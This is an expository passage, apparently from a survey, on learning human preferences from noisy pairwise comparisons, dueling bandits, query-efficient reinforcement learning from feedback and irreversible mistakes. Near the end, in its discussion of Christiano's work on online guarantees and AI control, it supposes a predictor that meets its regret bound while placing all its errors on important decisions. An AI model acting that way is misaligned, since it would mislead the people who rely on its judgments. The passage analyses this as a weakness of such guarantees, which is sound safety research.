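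Their method is a tournament in which the matches get longer each round. A match has one comparison in the first round, three in the second, five in the third, and so on. Most matches take place in the early rounds, when they are short, so n outcomes need fewer than 3n comparisons. The best outcome plays only one match per round, and its chance of losing a match shrinks quickly as the matches get longer. For the eight plans, the tournament takes 4 + 6 + 5 = 15 comparisons, and with a 10% error rate plan a wins it 87% of the time. With a million outcomes and the same error rate, it takes just under three million comparisons, and the best outcome still wins more than 85% of the time. To reduce the chance of failure to δ, the learner multiplies the length of every match by a constant times log(1/δ).

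Sorting takes on the order of n log(n/δ) comparisons. The log n is unavoidable because the learner has to order every pair of neighbours correctly. Only a direct comparison can show which of two neighbours is better, since every other outcome is either better than both or worse than both. There are n − 1 such pairs, so the chance of getting each one wrong has to be about δ/n. Sorting takes on the order of n log n comparisons even when every answer is correct, so for a fixed δ, wrong answers add only a constant factor.

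That factor can be large. An answer that is wrong with probability q carries at most

1 − q log₂(1/q) − (1 − q) log₂(1/(1 − q))

bits of information, which is 0.53 bits when q is 10% and only 0.03 when q is 40%. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing*, improved the lower bounds of Feige and colleagues by adding a term for this loss, which the learner pays even if it tolerates frequent failures. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) determines the exact factor for sorting long lists. It works out at about 2.3 times n log₂ n for a 10% error rate and 43 times for a 40% error rate, and it approaches 1 as errors disappear.

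These figures are for adaptive learners. Zhu and colleagues also show that a learner that must fix all its questions in advance needs at least on the order of n² comparisons to find the best outcome, because its questions must include the pair made up of the best and second-best outcomes, which could be any pair.

### When asking again doesn't help

With persistent errors, the learner gets only one answer about each pair and can't reliably recover the exact order. Suppose the error rate is a fixed 10%. Comparing a and b with the other six plans doesn't show which is better, because all six are worse than both. That leaves one answer about a and b, so no learner can guarantee picking the better of the two more than 90% of the time.

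*Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) looks instead for the order that contradicts the fewest answers, and proves that this order is probably close to the true one. The average outcome is off by a constant number of places, however large n is, and the worst is off by on the order of log n places.

The reason is much the same as for a majority vote. Suppose a wrong order disagrees with the true one on m pairs. It can fit the answers at least as well as the true order only if at least half of the answers about those pairs are wrong, which happens with probability at most exp(−2mγ²). With a 10% error rate and ten disputed pairs, this is about 4%. Asking many different questions works like repeating the same one, so large misplacements are unlikely even though small ones are common.

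Their algorithm needs only on the order of n log n questions, but its computing time is impractical. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound on the running time from the original proof. In that bound, the exponent of n is about 110,525/(1 − 2q)⁴ for an error rate of q, or roughly 270,000 when q is 10%. The paper's own algorithm, RiffleSort, takes time on the order of n log n if the error rate is below a quarter. It adds outcomes in batches that double the length of the list, finds an approximate place for each one, and then repairs the order locally. The paper also proves that no algorithm can reduce the displacements by more than a constant factor. It is still unknown whether an algorithm can be equally fast for error rates between a quarter and a half.

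A passive learner needs many more answers than an adaptive one. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) analyses an algorithm that receives N comparisons of random pairs drawn from n outcomes. It shows that no outcome is ranked more than about n²/N places from its true position, up to logarithmic factors. Reducing this error to a few places takes close to n² answers, or a million for 1,000 outcomes. An adaptive learner needs on the order of n log₂ n, or about 10,000.

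Like the guarantee of reaching the top 1%, all these bounds concern rank, not regret. For example, an outcome ranked two places too high could be c in a's place, which would give a regret of 0.30.

### What mistakes reveal

Random errors also have an advantage. Exact answers hide the size of a gap, but under the Bradley–Terry model the learner can calculate it from how often the person picks each outcome:

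gap = (1/s) · ln(P / (1 − P))

If she picks a over b 62.2% of the time, the logarithm is 0.5 and the gap is 0.05. If she picks a over c 95.3% of the time, the gap is 0.30. The learner has measured how much better a is than b and c without asking about any lotteries. Squaring U would change these frequencies, so the learner can tell U from its square. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) note in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that with a single objective, only a constant added to every utility is left undetermined. This assumes that s is known. Otherwise, the learner can measure only the product s · U.

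Errors can make it possible to learn weights that can't be learned from exact answers. In the earlier example, one plan in every pair was both faster and safer, so the learner could learn nothing about the person's weights from exact answers. Suppose a plan is faster by 0.10 and safer by 0.02. Someone with weights of 0.3 on speed and 0.7 on safety picks it 61% of the time, while someone with the opposite weights picks it 68% of the time, so the learner can tell them apart with enough answers. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* cites a result that a passive learner can recover linear weights efficiently from Bradley–Terry answers, provided that the pairs vary enough in every direction.

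Measuring a gap usually takes more answers than finding out which outcome is better. If the gap between a and b is 0.05, the typical error in its estimate after 100 answers is about 0.02, or about 40% of the gap.

### When the error model is wrong

The learner can infer gaps from the frequencies only if it knows how gaps produce errors. Suppose it assumes that s is 10, but the person is less consistent, with an s of 5. She picks a over c only 82% of the time, so the learner calculates a gap of 0.15. If its designers accept a regret of up to 0.20, it may settle for c, although the true loss is 0.30.

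Since this mistake halves every gap, it doesn't change which gambles look best, and the learner can correct it by rescaling so that a is worth 1 and h is worth 0. Rescaling doesn't help if the person is more consistent about some outcomes than others. Suppose her s is 10 when she compares a with c, but only 4 when she compares c with h, because h is unfamiliar. She picks c over h 94% of the time, and a learner that assumes an s of 10 throughout calculates a gap of 0.28 instead of 0.70. Adding the correct gap of 0.30 between a and c gives a total of 0.58, so rescaling puts U(c) at 0.28/0.58 = 0.48. The learner therefore prefers an even chance of a or h, worth 0.50, to c, and the person loses 0.20.

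The shape of F matters too, especially for large gaps. Suppose Thurstone's model is scaled to agree with the Bradley–Terry model about a and b. If the person picks one plan over another 99.9% of the time, the gap is 0.69 under the Bradley–Terry model but 0.50 under Thurstone's. If the true error rate is a fixed 10%, a learner that assumes the Bradley–Terry model with s = 10 calculates a gap of 0.22 for every pair.

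The learner can detect this last mistake because the gap between a and c must equal the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c, and 0.22 isn't 0.44. But a wrong s that is the same for every pair passes this test, since it multiplies all gaps by the same number. To find the right s, the learner needs other information about the size of at least one gap, such as the answer to a question about a lottery.

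### Why a wide range of utilities is expensive

When the gap is large, the person hardly ever makes a mistake, so her error rate is hard to measure. To estimate the gap between a and h directly with a typical error of 0.02, the learner would need about 550,000 answers, of which about 25 would be mistakes. Measuring the seven gaps between neighbouring plans and adding them up takes only about 9,200 answers for the same precision.

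The same effect makes many theoretical bounds grow exponentially with the range of utilities. A small error in the estimated probability P becomes an error in the estimated gap that is larger by a factor of one over the slope of the logistic curve. This factor is 4 at a gap of zero (for s = 1) and grows roughly like e^gap as the curve flattens. The κ in Wu and Sun's regret bound comes from this factor. For the eight plans with s = 10, κ is about 22,000, as it was for trajectories of ten steps.

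Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that the exponential growth is a real weakness of earlier algorithms, not just the result of a loose proof. Some of these algorithms compare each new response from a language model with one from the original, weaker model. In the example, this would be like comparing every plan with h. Plan a beats h 99.995% of the time and plan c beats it 99.91% of the time, so the learner can hardly tell a from c, although they differ by 0.30.

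Their algorithm keeps replacing the comparison partner with a better one. At each stage, it looks for responses that usually beat the current partner. Even if the partner is poor, these responses are better by at least a constant amount, so they can serve as the next partner. After about R stages, where R is the range of rewards, the partner is good enough for the answers to distinguish the best responses from the merely decent ones. The number of samples grows like R⁷ instead of e^R.

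This is a big improvement for very wide ranges but not for moderate ones. If R is 10, R⁷ is ten million while e^R is about 22,000, and R⁷ is smaller only when R is above about 22. These figures ignore constants, and the algorithm may need far fewer samples than its bound. The experimental gains were also small. After three rounds of training an 8-billion-parameter language model, the new method had a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts, as judged by a reward model rather than people, against 73.0% and 72.4% for two earlier methods.

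*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) avoids the exponential factor by measuring preference regret instead of ordinary regret. Preference regret is the difference between how often the best response would beat a comparison partner and how often the chosen response would. But preference regret can be small even when the loss in utility is large. For example, if the partner is h, choosing c instead of a has a preference regret of less than 0.001.

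Two papers from September 2026 keep the ordinary definition and allow very general classes of utility functions. The algorithm in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) first picks the option that looks best, then a second option that has a high estimated reward or whose gap from the first is still uncertain. The algorithm in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) chooses both options together, by adding their estimated rewards to the uncertainty about the gap between them. Both algorithms end up mostly comparing good options with each other. These options are close in value, so the logistic curve is steep and each answer is informative.

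In both regret bounds, the main term no longer contains the exponential factor. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons is statistically as efficient as observing rewards directly. The earlier "localisation" technique, which Zhang and colleagues build on, gives good bounds only once the learner's estimates are close to the truth. Ben Yahmed and colleagues object that the regret before that point can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues claim that in their algorithm, the number of rounds with large errors grows only logarithmically.

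Each bound still contains the exponential factor, in a term that is smaller than the main one only when the number of rounds, T, is large enough. Suppose the main term is √T and the other is κ · ln T, with κ at 22,000. The second term is larger until T reaches about 340 billion, far more questions than any person could answer.

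## Can an agent keep both regret and questions low while it acts?

Most of the algorithms so far ask their questions first and choose afterwards. An agent in daily use has to keep doing both. Each round brings a new situation, and the agent may query H before it acts. An answer in one round can make some later queries unnecessary. How many depends on how much the situations have in common.

### Eighteen questions in 10,000 rounds

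Suppose an assistant must decide, for each incoming message, whether to interrupt the person or hold the message until the evening. Each message has an urgency score x, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The person prefers an interruption if x is above some threshold θ and prefers to wait otherwise. The assistant knows that a threshold exists but not its value, and H answers exactly.

Suppose θ is 0.5 and the first message scores 0.8. The assistant asks, learns that interrupting is better, and never needs to ask about a score above 0.8 again. The second message scores 0.3, and H answers that holding it is better. After that, the assistant asks only about scores between 0.3 and 0.8, and each new question narrows this range. It has no regret, because it asks whenever it doesn't yet know which action is better.

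To count the questions, consider round t. The assistant has to ask only if the newest of the t scores is closer to the threshold than every earlier score on the same side. Among t scores there are two such closest scores, one on each side, unless all t lie on the same side, in which case there is only one. That happens with probability 2/2ᵗ, so the average number of closest scores is 2 − 2/2ᵗ. The newest score is as likely as any other to be one of them, so the probability of a question in round t is

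(2 − 2/2ᵗ) / t

Adding this up over T rounds gives twice the harmonic number S_T = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, minus twice the sum of 1/(t · 2ᵗ), which quickly approaches ln 2. The expected number of questions is therefore

Q(T) ≈ 2S_T − 2 ln 2

For 10,000 rounds, S_T is 9.79, so the assistant asks about 19.58 − 1.39 = 18.2 questions. It asks half of them in the first 100 rounds. Another 10,000 rounds would add only 1.4 questions.

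A threshold of 0.5 is the worst case. For other thresholds, the same argument gives 2S_T + ln θ + ln(1 − θ), which is about 15 when θ is 0.01. The assistant also loses little by having to wait for messages to arrive. If it could make up messages to ask about, it could use bisection to narrow the threshold to a range of width 1/16,384 with 14 questions. On average, fewer than one of the 10,000 real messages would fall into that range.

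### Asking only when the answer matters

The count of 18 depends on the scores being random. If each message's score fell in the middle of the remaining range, the assistant would have to ask about every message, even though most wrong decisions would lose very little. Suppose interrupting is better than holding by x − θ, so that a wrong decision about a message with a score of 0.51 loses 0.01. The assistant can then ask only when each action might lose more than 0.01. Each answer removes more than 0.01 from the range, so it asks fewer than 100 questions in any number of rounds, whatever the order of the messages. But it may lose up to 0.01 in each round, or up to 100 over 10,000 rounds.

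The same rule works for any utility class. In each new situation, the agent calculates each action's maximum regret over 𝒰ₜ, the set of utility functions consistent with H's answers so far. If some action's maximum regret is at most ε, the agent takes that action without asking; otherwise, it queries H. This amounts to applying the stopping rule for minimax regret in every round.

The rule saves no questions if the person's view of one message reveals nothing about her view of the next, because the surviving functions then disagree about every new message. Theorists often measure how much situations reveal about each other with the eluder dimension, d. It is the length of the longest sequence of situations in which each one could still surprise the learner by more than some tolerance after the learner has observed all the earlier ones. For a utility that is a weighted sum of m features, d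 is about m, up to logarithmic factors, and for unrelated situations it is the number of situations.

### When the answers contain errors

A single wrong answer could make the assistant exclude the true threshold for good. Sekhari and colleagues avoid this by discarding a function only when it fits the answers poorly as a whole. Their algorithm, AURORA, works as follows:

1. It keeps every function in the class whose predictions on the past questions are close enough to a running estimate. The margin is wide enough that the true function very probably survives.
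2. In each new situation, it lists the actions that are best according to at least one surviving function.
3. If there is only one such action, it takes it without asking.
4. If there are several, it picks two of them and asks the person to compare them.

AURORA at first draws both actions in the pair at random from the list, which is a fast way to learn. Once its estimate of the accumulated regret reaches about √T, it switches to favouring actions that already look good.

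The guarantee depends on the gap Δ between the best action and the second best in the situation where they are closest. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of actions, the bounds are

R(T) ≤ min(√T, d/Δ) and Q(T) ≤ min(T, d²/Δ²)

AURORA doesn't need to know Δ. For a million rounds and d = 5, the bounds are:

| Smallest gap Δ | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 250,000 |
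| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

When the gap is large, neither the regret bound nor the query bound grows with the number of rounds T, apart from logarithmic factors. When the gap is small, the agent may have to ask in every round. Sekhari and colleagues prove that this limit isn't specific to their algorithm. With A actions, every algorithm has regret on the order of √(AT) on some problem. Any algorithm whose regret never exceeds that order must also ask on the order of T questions on some problem with a gap of √(A/T).

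The short formulas understate the effect of the number of actions, because the full query bound contains a factor of A³. With ten actions, even the first row of the table would allow 2.5 million questions in a million rounds, so the bound would guarantee no saving. Sekhari and colleagues think some increase in questions is reasonable, since ten actions form a hundred ordered pairs, but they leave open whether it has to be this large.

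The message example has no smallest gap, because scores can be arbitrarily close to the threshold. For such problems, Sekhari and colleagues give a second pair of bounds that depend on how often the gap is small. Here these bounds again don't rule out a question in every round, which is too pessimistic for random messages. Suppose the person follows the Bradley–Terry model with s = 10. After n answers about messages near the threshold, a 95% confidence range for θ is about 0.8/√n wide, which is also the probability that a new message falls into it. An agent that asks only about messages in this range asks roughly (1.2T)^(2/3) questions, or about 500 in 10,000 rounds, and its total regret is roughly 1. Errors in the answers thus raise the number of questions from 18 to about 500, which is still only one message in twenty.

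### When the person has to live with both options

The assistant could ask about interrupting without interrupting, but an agent in a dueling bandit problem must take the actions it asks about. In each round, it takes two actions and learns which one the person preferred. For example, a music service might play two songs and watch which one the listener replays. (A bandit problem is one in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine.) When the best action depends on the situation, the problem is called a contextual dueling bandit. Sekhari and colleagues designed AURORA for this problem.

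Regret now includes the reward lost while learning, because the shortfalls of both options count, as they do for Wu and Sun's agent. (Some papers average the two shortfalls.) Among the eight plans, the only pair with no regret is plan a with itself, and that comparison reveals nothing. When AURORA doesn't need a comparison, it plays its one remaining candidate twice.

In the message example, every question would now mean trying both actions on the same message, and one of those actions is wrong by |x − 0.5|. The first question adds 0.25 to regret on average. Later questions concern messages closer and closer to the threshold, and the expected total approaches 1 but never exceeds it, however long the assistant runs. The assistant's regret is therefore still very low, though no longer zero.

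A dueling agent with low regret must eventually stop trying bad options, but it may keep asking about good ones forever. Sekhari and colleagues point out that an earlier algorithm, MinMaxDB, has the same worst-case regret bound as AURORA but queries the person in every round.

Sekhari and colleagues also use AURORA for imitation learning, in which an agent learns a multi-step task from an expert. They run a separate copy of AURORA for each step. At each step, the expert compares two actions by how well things would go if she took over afterwards. The agent can end up outperforming the expert because she may recognise a better action than the one she would have chosen. For example, a chess player who overlooks a strong move may still recognise that it is better than her own when she compares the two. DAgger, an older method that asks the expert what she would do, has no such guarantee. The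 bounds on regret and on the number of questions are both larger than before by a factor equal to the number of steps.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

In a Markov decision process, the agent usually has to learn both how the world works and what the person wants. Learning how the world works may take millions of trajectories, too many for a person to judge. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* separates the two kinds of learning by putting an interface between the person and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which requires a numerical reward for every trajectory.

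The interface, called P2R, records one trajectory of a random policy as a fixed reference and keeps a set of reward functions consistent with the person's answers. When the learning algorithm queries the reward of a new trajectory, P2R checks how much these functions disagree about the difference in reward between that trajectory and the reference. If they nearly agree, P2R returns the value from any one of them without asking the person. Otherwise, it asks her to compare the two trajectories many times, converts the share of answers favoring the new trajectory into a reward difference, and removes the functions inconsistent with it.

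Each time P2R turns to the person, it has found a trajectory that could still surprise it, and the eluder dimension of the reward class limits how often that can happen. The total number of questions is on the order of

d² / (α² · g²)

where α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities, and g is the error in the rewards that the learning algorithm can tolerate. The number of practice runs doesn't appear. Suppose the reward depends on five features, α is 0.2 and g is 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the person answers about 62,500 questions, whether the agent practises a million times or a billion.

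This helps when the world is complicated and the person's wishes are simple. It helps less when the class allows a separate reward for every action in every state. With |S| states, |A| actions and trajectories of n steps, the paper's bounds are then about n³|S||A|/ε² practice runs and n²|S|²|A|²/(α²ε²) questions. With 100 states, five actions and ten steps, the bound on questions is at least 50 times the bound on practice runs. The true numbers may be lower, but here the guarantee does little to limit the person's work.

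The fixed reference is also a weakness, because α becomes tiny once the agent beats it nearly every time. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the reference.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* compares P2R with learning the whole reward function before any training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Learning the reward function first works if a good set of examples already exists. Otherwise, the learner has to reach all the relevant parts of the world to collect them, which can be as hard as the original problem. P2R leaves this exploration to the learning algorithm.

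The paper also adapts one learning algorithm directly, without an interface. The number of questions then grows in proportion to d instead of d³, but it also depends on how hard it is to learn how the world works, a dependence P2R avoids. Another way to save questions is to have the person rank K trajectories at once. In the standard ranking model, a ranking of K items contains K/2 independent comparisons, so the number of questions falls by a factor of about K. According to the paper, this probably would not work with people, because P2R would have to show someone many copies of the same two trajectories in one list, and she is unlikely to judge each copy afresh.

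P2R requires that the person sometimes make mistakes, and that we know how her error rate depends on the gap in reward between the two trajectories. The paper proves that if she always picks the better trajectory, the best policy can remain undetermined however many comparisons she makes, because the order of single trajectories doesn't settle which policy has the higher average reward. Gambles were hard to rank for the same reason. The best policy can also remain undetermined if we don't know how her error rate depends on the gap, even if we have narrowed it down to two possible relationships.

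### Fewer interruptions

Answering 1,000 questions in one sitting is easier for a person than being available at 1,000 unpredictable moments. P2R collects answers in a limited number of batches. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* builds its method around batches.

Its simpler algorithm estimates the reward weights from all answers so far, then adds random noise to the estimate, with more noise in directions where it has less data. It trains a policy for these noisy weights, runs it, and asks the person to compare the result with a run of the previous policy. The noise makes the agent try things it would otherwise neglect. With m features, the regret is on the order of √(κm³T), but the person has to answer in every round.

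The improved version keeps collecting pairs of runs without asking about them. It tracks how much the answers for all these pairs would reveal about the weights, and asks only when this quantity has grown by a factor of 1 + C since the last batch. It then picks the most informative pairs, one at a time, until their answers would reveal as much as asking about every pair once. One person can answer the whole batch at once, or several people can split it. With C = 1, the regret bound rises by a factor of only √2. With five suitably scaled features and 10,000 rounds, the agent interrupts the person at most about 55 times.

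In the worst case, the total number of questions is still on the order of T, because the lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues applies here too. Typical problems may be easier. The paper tested this on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, with a program answering the questions in place of a person. Of the three variants, the one that chose its questions performed best and asked far fewer questions than the others. This is encouraging, but balancing a pole is a simple task, and the simulated person followed the assumed error model.

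A designer who cares only about the final policy can use a variant that ignores losses while exploring. After about κm³/ε² rounds, it outputs a policy within ε of the best, but its regret during learning may grow in proportion to T. The paper leaves open whether one algorithm can have both guarantees.

All these query bounds get worse as the class of possible rewards gets richer. In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) drop the assumption that reward is a weighted sum of known features. They assume only that the reward and the environment's dynamics are smooth in a precise sense, so similar actions in similar states have similar results. Their agent runs two policies in each episode and gets one bit of feedback, the person's preference between them. They prove that average regret per episode still goes to zero and computing time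 grows only polynomially.

The rate depends on the smoothness. For K episodes, regret grows like

K^(1 − (b − 1)²/(2b(b + 1)))

where b is larger for smoother functions and smaller when states and actions have more dimensions. If b is 2, regret grows like K^(11/12), and halving the average regret takes 4,096 times as many episodes. If b is 6, it takes about ten times as many. The theorem therefore shows that one bit per episode is enough in principle, but for rough functions a person would have to answer for an impossibly long time.

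### Several people who are all slightly wrong

Training data usually come from many annotators, and each may lean in some direction. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, allow for this. In each of K episodes, M sources compare the agent's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. A source may deviate from the ideal answer probabilities in any pattern, as long as its deviations add up to at most ω over all episodes. Their algorithm has a regret on the order of

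√(K/M) + ω

and they prove that no algorithm can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors. Take 10,000 episodes and ω = 10, which would allow every probability to be off by 0.001. Ignoring constants, four sources give a regret of 50 + 10 = 60 and 100 sources give 10 + 10 = 20. Beyond that point, the sources' shared bias matters more than the randomness in their answers, and hiring more people hardly helps.

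A learner that pools all the answers and treats them as unbiased can do much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case where its regret is on the order of ω√K, or 1,000 in this example. The learner is overconfident in an estimate skewed by the biased answers, so it keeps choosing actions that only look good. Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to episodes it is still uncertain about, which limits how far a small group of biased answers can shift the estimate.

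The guarantee requires the bias to fade over time. If each source is off by 0.01 in every episode, ω is K/100 and regret grows in proportion to K. The result also doesn't reduce the number of questions, since every source labels every episode and 100 sources would answer a million questions in total. Shi and colleagues bound preference regret, which can be small even when the loss in utility is large.

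### Waiting to be corrected

An agent can act as it thinks best and learn when the person objects, instead of asking in advance. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study an agent that performs a series of tasks for the same person. The agent knows each task's own reward, such as points for parking a car, but not the person's concerns that apply to every task, such as not boxing in the neighbours. In each task the agent proposes a policy. If that policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person shows the agent what she would have done. This setting does not use H, and the agent learns from demonstrations instead of comparisons.

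The agent starts with a region that contains all possible weights for these concerns and acts on the weights at its centre. When the person corrects it, her demonstration must score better than the agent's policy under the true weights, though it scored no better under the weights at the centre. This rules out at least half of the region. The agent encloses the remainder in the smallest possible ellipsoid, moves to its centre and carries on. With m unknown weights between −1 and 1, the number of corrections is at most

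2m(m + 1) · ln(4√m/ε)

For five weights and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 310 corrections, regardless of the number or order of tasks. Amin and colleagues also prove that every algorithm needs at least on the order of m log(1/ε) corrections in the worst case.

If the agent can design the tasks, it needs only on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. It sets up a world in which every state offers a choice between staying and leaving for a neutral state. It then adjusts the task's reward in each state to run a bisection on all the states at once, and seven demonstrations are enough to find every state's value to within 0.01. This is far fewer than the number of comparisons needed, because each demonstration contains an answer for every state. With 100 unknown values, seven demonstrations contain 700 such answers.

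The limit of 310 corrections doesn't include the work of checking the agent's policy in every task, which the person must do to know whether to object. For 10,000 tasks, she makes 10,000 checks. Amin and colleagues reply that she need only notice whether a policy is bad, and that a flaw she doesn't notice is arguably not a mistake. This is reasonable for a badly parked car, which she can see, but less so for harm that appears later. An agent that asks when its surviving utility functions disagree doesn't need her to check every task, because it can tell when it is uncertain.

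The 310 corrections don't limit regret to a fixed amount either. A policy that falls short by just under 0.05 brings no correction, so the loss over 10,000 tasks could reach nearly 500. If the person can judge only what the agent has already done, each of the 310 mistakes happens before she can correct it, which is acceptable only if she can put it right. The guarantee is also weaker in that version, because a single trajectory depends partly on luck. The agent has to average over many corrections, and their number grows like m²/ε² instead of m² log(m/ε).

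### Choosing whom to ask, and at what price

So far, every question has cost the same. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives each teacher a price and an error rate. In each round of its model, the Hidden Utility Bandit, the agent either pulls one of several "arms", each of which produces an item at random, or pays a teacher to compare two items. When the agent pulls an arm, the person gets the item's utility, but the agent sees only which item it was. The person gets nothing in a round spent on a question. All teachers have the same utility function and follow the Bradley–Terry model, but some are more consistent than others.

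Their made-up example is a program that recommends machine learning conferences to a PhD student. Papers on applications are worth 8 to her, papers on benchmarks 5 and theory papers 1. At ICLR, 80% of papers are about applications and 20% are theory, for an average of 6.6. At ICML, 20% are about applications and 80% about benchmarks, for an average of 5.6, so ICLR is better. But if application papers were worth 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and ICML would be better even though she ranks the three types in the same order. The program has to find out whether application papers are worth more than 6.33 to her.

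The agent can ask three professors. One answers at random. Another almost never errs, so her answers reveal only the ranking. The third errs often, and Freedman and colleagues note that asking him can be more informative, because how often he errs depends on the gap in value between the options. With their numbers, however, he prefers application papers to benchmark papers 50.75% of the time if the gap is 3 and 50.25% if it is 1, and telling these apart would take tens of thousands of answers. A moderately consistent professor would choose application papers 82% of the time if the gap is 3 and 62% if it is 1, so a few dozen answers could be enough.

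The professors charge nothing, but each question uses up a day on which the student could have read a paper worth about 6 to her. If the program is recommending the wrong conference, she loses 1.0 a day. In their comparison of teacher selection methods, Freedman and colleagues count each day as worth 1% less than the day before. At that rate, correcting the mistake is worth about 99, so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 6% chance of correcting the recommendation.

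Because of this trade-off, the Active Teacher Selection paper measures regret against the best possible policy for an agent that starts out knowing as little as the learner and also has to ask questions. An ideal agent that always picks the best conference would never need to ask, so comparing against it would count every question as a loss, even a worthwhile one. The benchmark policy is usually infeasible to compute exactly, so Active Teacher Selection approximates it by simulating many possible futures before each move. The approximation improves with more computation, but the paper gives no bound on how close it comes in a given time.

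In simulations with 20 such problems and 1,000 rounds each, the algorithm earned more than methods that explore for a fixed 50, 100 or 200 rounds and then stop learning. It also did much better when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random. The comparison with the fixed methods probably overstates its advantage, because those methods estimated utilities from the answers of the professor who errs almost half the time.

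One can estimate how much a better teacher is worth from the information in her answers. By this measure, a teacher who errs 10% of the time is worth up to about 18 times as much per answer as one who errs 40% of the time. For large language models, Freedman and colleagues cite three projects in which annotators and researchers disagreed on 23% to 37% of comparisons. If two people err independently and equally often, these figures correspond to error rates of about 13% and 25%, or 0.44 and 0.20 bits per answer. The more accurate answers would then be worth about twice as much. This estimate treats all disagreement as error, as the Hidden Utility Bandit does. If some of the annotators simply want different things, paying for a more consistent annotator gives a more precise measurement of one person's preferences.

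## What if a mistake cannot be undone?

If the assistant in the message example interrupts someone at a bad moment, the person loses a little, and the next message arrives as it would have anyway. Most regret bounds assume that mistakes are like this. They limit an agent's total loss but allow some bad rounds, so they can fail when one bad round spoils all the later ones.

Kosoy (2019) gives a small example in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can go left or right in each round. As long as it goes left, it gets a reward of 1 per round. If it ever goes right, it enters a second state and gets 0 from then on, whatever it does. Kosoy calls a state like this a trap. In another world, left and right swap roles. An agent that can't tell the two worlds apart has to guess, so over 10,000 rounds its expected regret is about 5,000 or more in at least one of them. A single step to the right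 reveals which world the agent is in, but if that step leads into the trap, the agent can no longer use the information.

Theorists exclude such cases in several ways. Some assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Some return it to the start after every episode. Others compare it only with the best it could still do from its current state, so an agent in a trap has no further regret, because all actions there are equally worthless. Kosoy points out that an algorithm with this kind of guarantee for enough environments eventually enters every trap it encounters, because it keeps exploring at random.

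### What a bound on the total promises

Suppose a loss of 1 in a round stands for a catastrophe, and an algorithm keeps its regret below 100 over 10,000 rounds. Its average regret is small, less than 0.01 per round, but the bound still allows 99 catastrophes.

In *Online guarantees and AI control*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano examines what such a bound implies. An online guarantee means that, on any sequence of cases, a predictor's total prediction quality is close to that of the best fixed predictor in some comparison class, and the difference between the two is the predictor's regret. The more common guarantee in machine learning holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, and Christiano notes that in realistic use they normally don't.

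The size of the regret depends on whether the learner can judge options it hasn't tried. A weather forecaster that sees each day's weather can score 1,000 forecasting rules at once, so its regret grows with the natural logarithm of the number of rules, which is about 7 for 1,000 rules. An agent that must use a strategy to find out how good it is may have to try all 1,000, and its regret grows in proportion to their number. The agent can't safely learn this way if one of the strategies is fatal.

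Christiano also shows that the errors could all fall on important decisions. Suppose a predictor does at least as well as a human overall and can also foresee some trivial detail that looks random to people. Each correct prediction of this detail puts it ahead of the human and leaves room for a bad prediction elsewhere. If it gains the equivalent of 5,000 correct answers this way, and people rely on it for 500 important decisions, it can get all 500 wrong and still satisfy the guarantee.

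Christiano considers this behaviour very unnatural and suggests a stricter comparison class, which includes strategies that use the predictor. A human who consulted the predictor about the trivial detail but made the 500 important decisions herself would do much better than the predictor alone, so the predictor would fail the stricter test. Christiano finds this solution unsatisfying. Even under the stricter test, a regret of ten means that ten of the 500 decisions may still be wrong.

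A bound on the total number of mistakes is useful when people can repeat a task. If a machine tests whether another system is reliable and gets one test in ten wrong, people can run more tests. But if the bound permits 1,000 more mistakes than the machine has made so far, it may answer the next 1,000 questions wrong, and one of them may concern something irreversible. Designers can't make the machine use up these mistakes during training either, because they would have to know the exact limit and find every case that the machine gets wrong.

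### Is value learning only asymptotically safe?

In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Cohen argues that nobody can guarantee with probability 1 that an agent will be safe in every round of its life, even if it learns values correctly. Such an agent can come to believe in almost any utility function, depending on what it observes, and some sequence of observations would presumably convince it that every human was better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, and the probability that they produce this sequence is tiny but not zero.

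The argument doesn't rule out asymptotic safety, or safety in the long run. Over time, the observed frequency of flipped bits approaches its true, very low rate, and a competent learner should be able to allow for the flips. Cohen is willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays and uses it to ask whether designers can aim for anything stronger than asymptotic safety.

Cosmic rays are a minor threat because, as one commenter on the post objected, an agent that has seen more evidence would plausibly need more false evidence to change its mind. The bigger problem is that asymptotic safety guarantees little, since an agent that causes a disaster in its first year and behaves perfectly afterward is asymptotically safe. Another commenter proposed bounding the probability that the agent is still more than ε short of the best after T rounds. This would at least cover finite times, but not what happens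 before round T.

### Handing control to an advisor

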